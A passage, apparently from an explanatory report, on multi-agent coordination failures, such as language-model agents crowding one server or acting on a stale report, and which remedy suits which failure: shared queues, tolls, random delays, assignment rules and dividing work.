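| A scheduler with the two-round-old report | The same, but it believes that A is still down | 2 |

With the old report, the scheduler does worse than nine agents that all go to A. An operator can avoid this by putting all jobs in one queue and letting each server take a job whenever it has room. A recovered server then starts taking jobs without waiting for a report. But all agents have to use the queue, and someone has to decide who goes first. If the same agent always comes last, the group completes eight jobs every round, but that agent may never get a place.

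### Which remedy fits which failure

Tolls and difference rewards are most useful when agents acting in their own interest make the group worse off, as with the two search tools. They can help only a little in the server game, where the equilibrium is just 0.11 jobs below the independent-choice benchmark. Language-model agents lost more than that because nearly all of them chose A. Private random numbers address that problem directly if the model uses them.

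When agents overreact to the same news, the operator should reduce how many respond at once. Random delays and partial switching do this, and warning only a minority had a similar effect on the two roads. A toll that rises with the crowd is risky here because it gives agents a stronger reason to move.

Small pools with tight deadlines need an assignment rule, because rewards cannot prevent the losses that occur by chance when agents choose independently and at random. If agents belong to different owners who will not accept a common scheduler, a reservation system can still assign places one at a time, and bidding can divide a resource that does not come in whole units.

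If all agents work on the same bug, the operator has to divide the work, as Carlini did, before a lock or planner can spread them out. If capacity is unused because a report is out of date, the operator needs to fix the report or let servers take jobs themselves, because prices and schedules based on the old figures would send agents to the wrong place.
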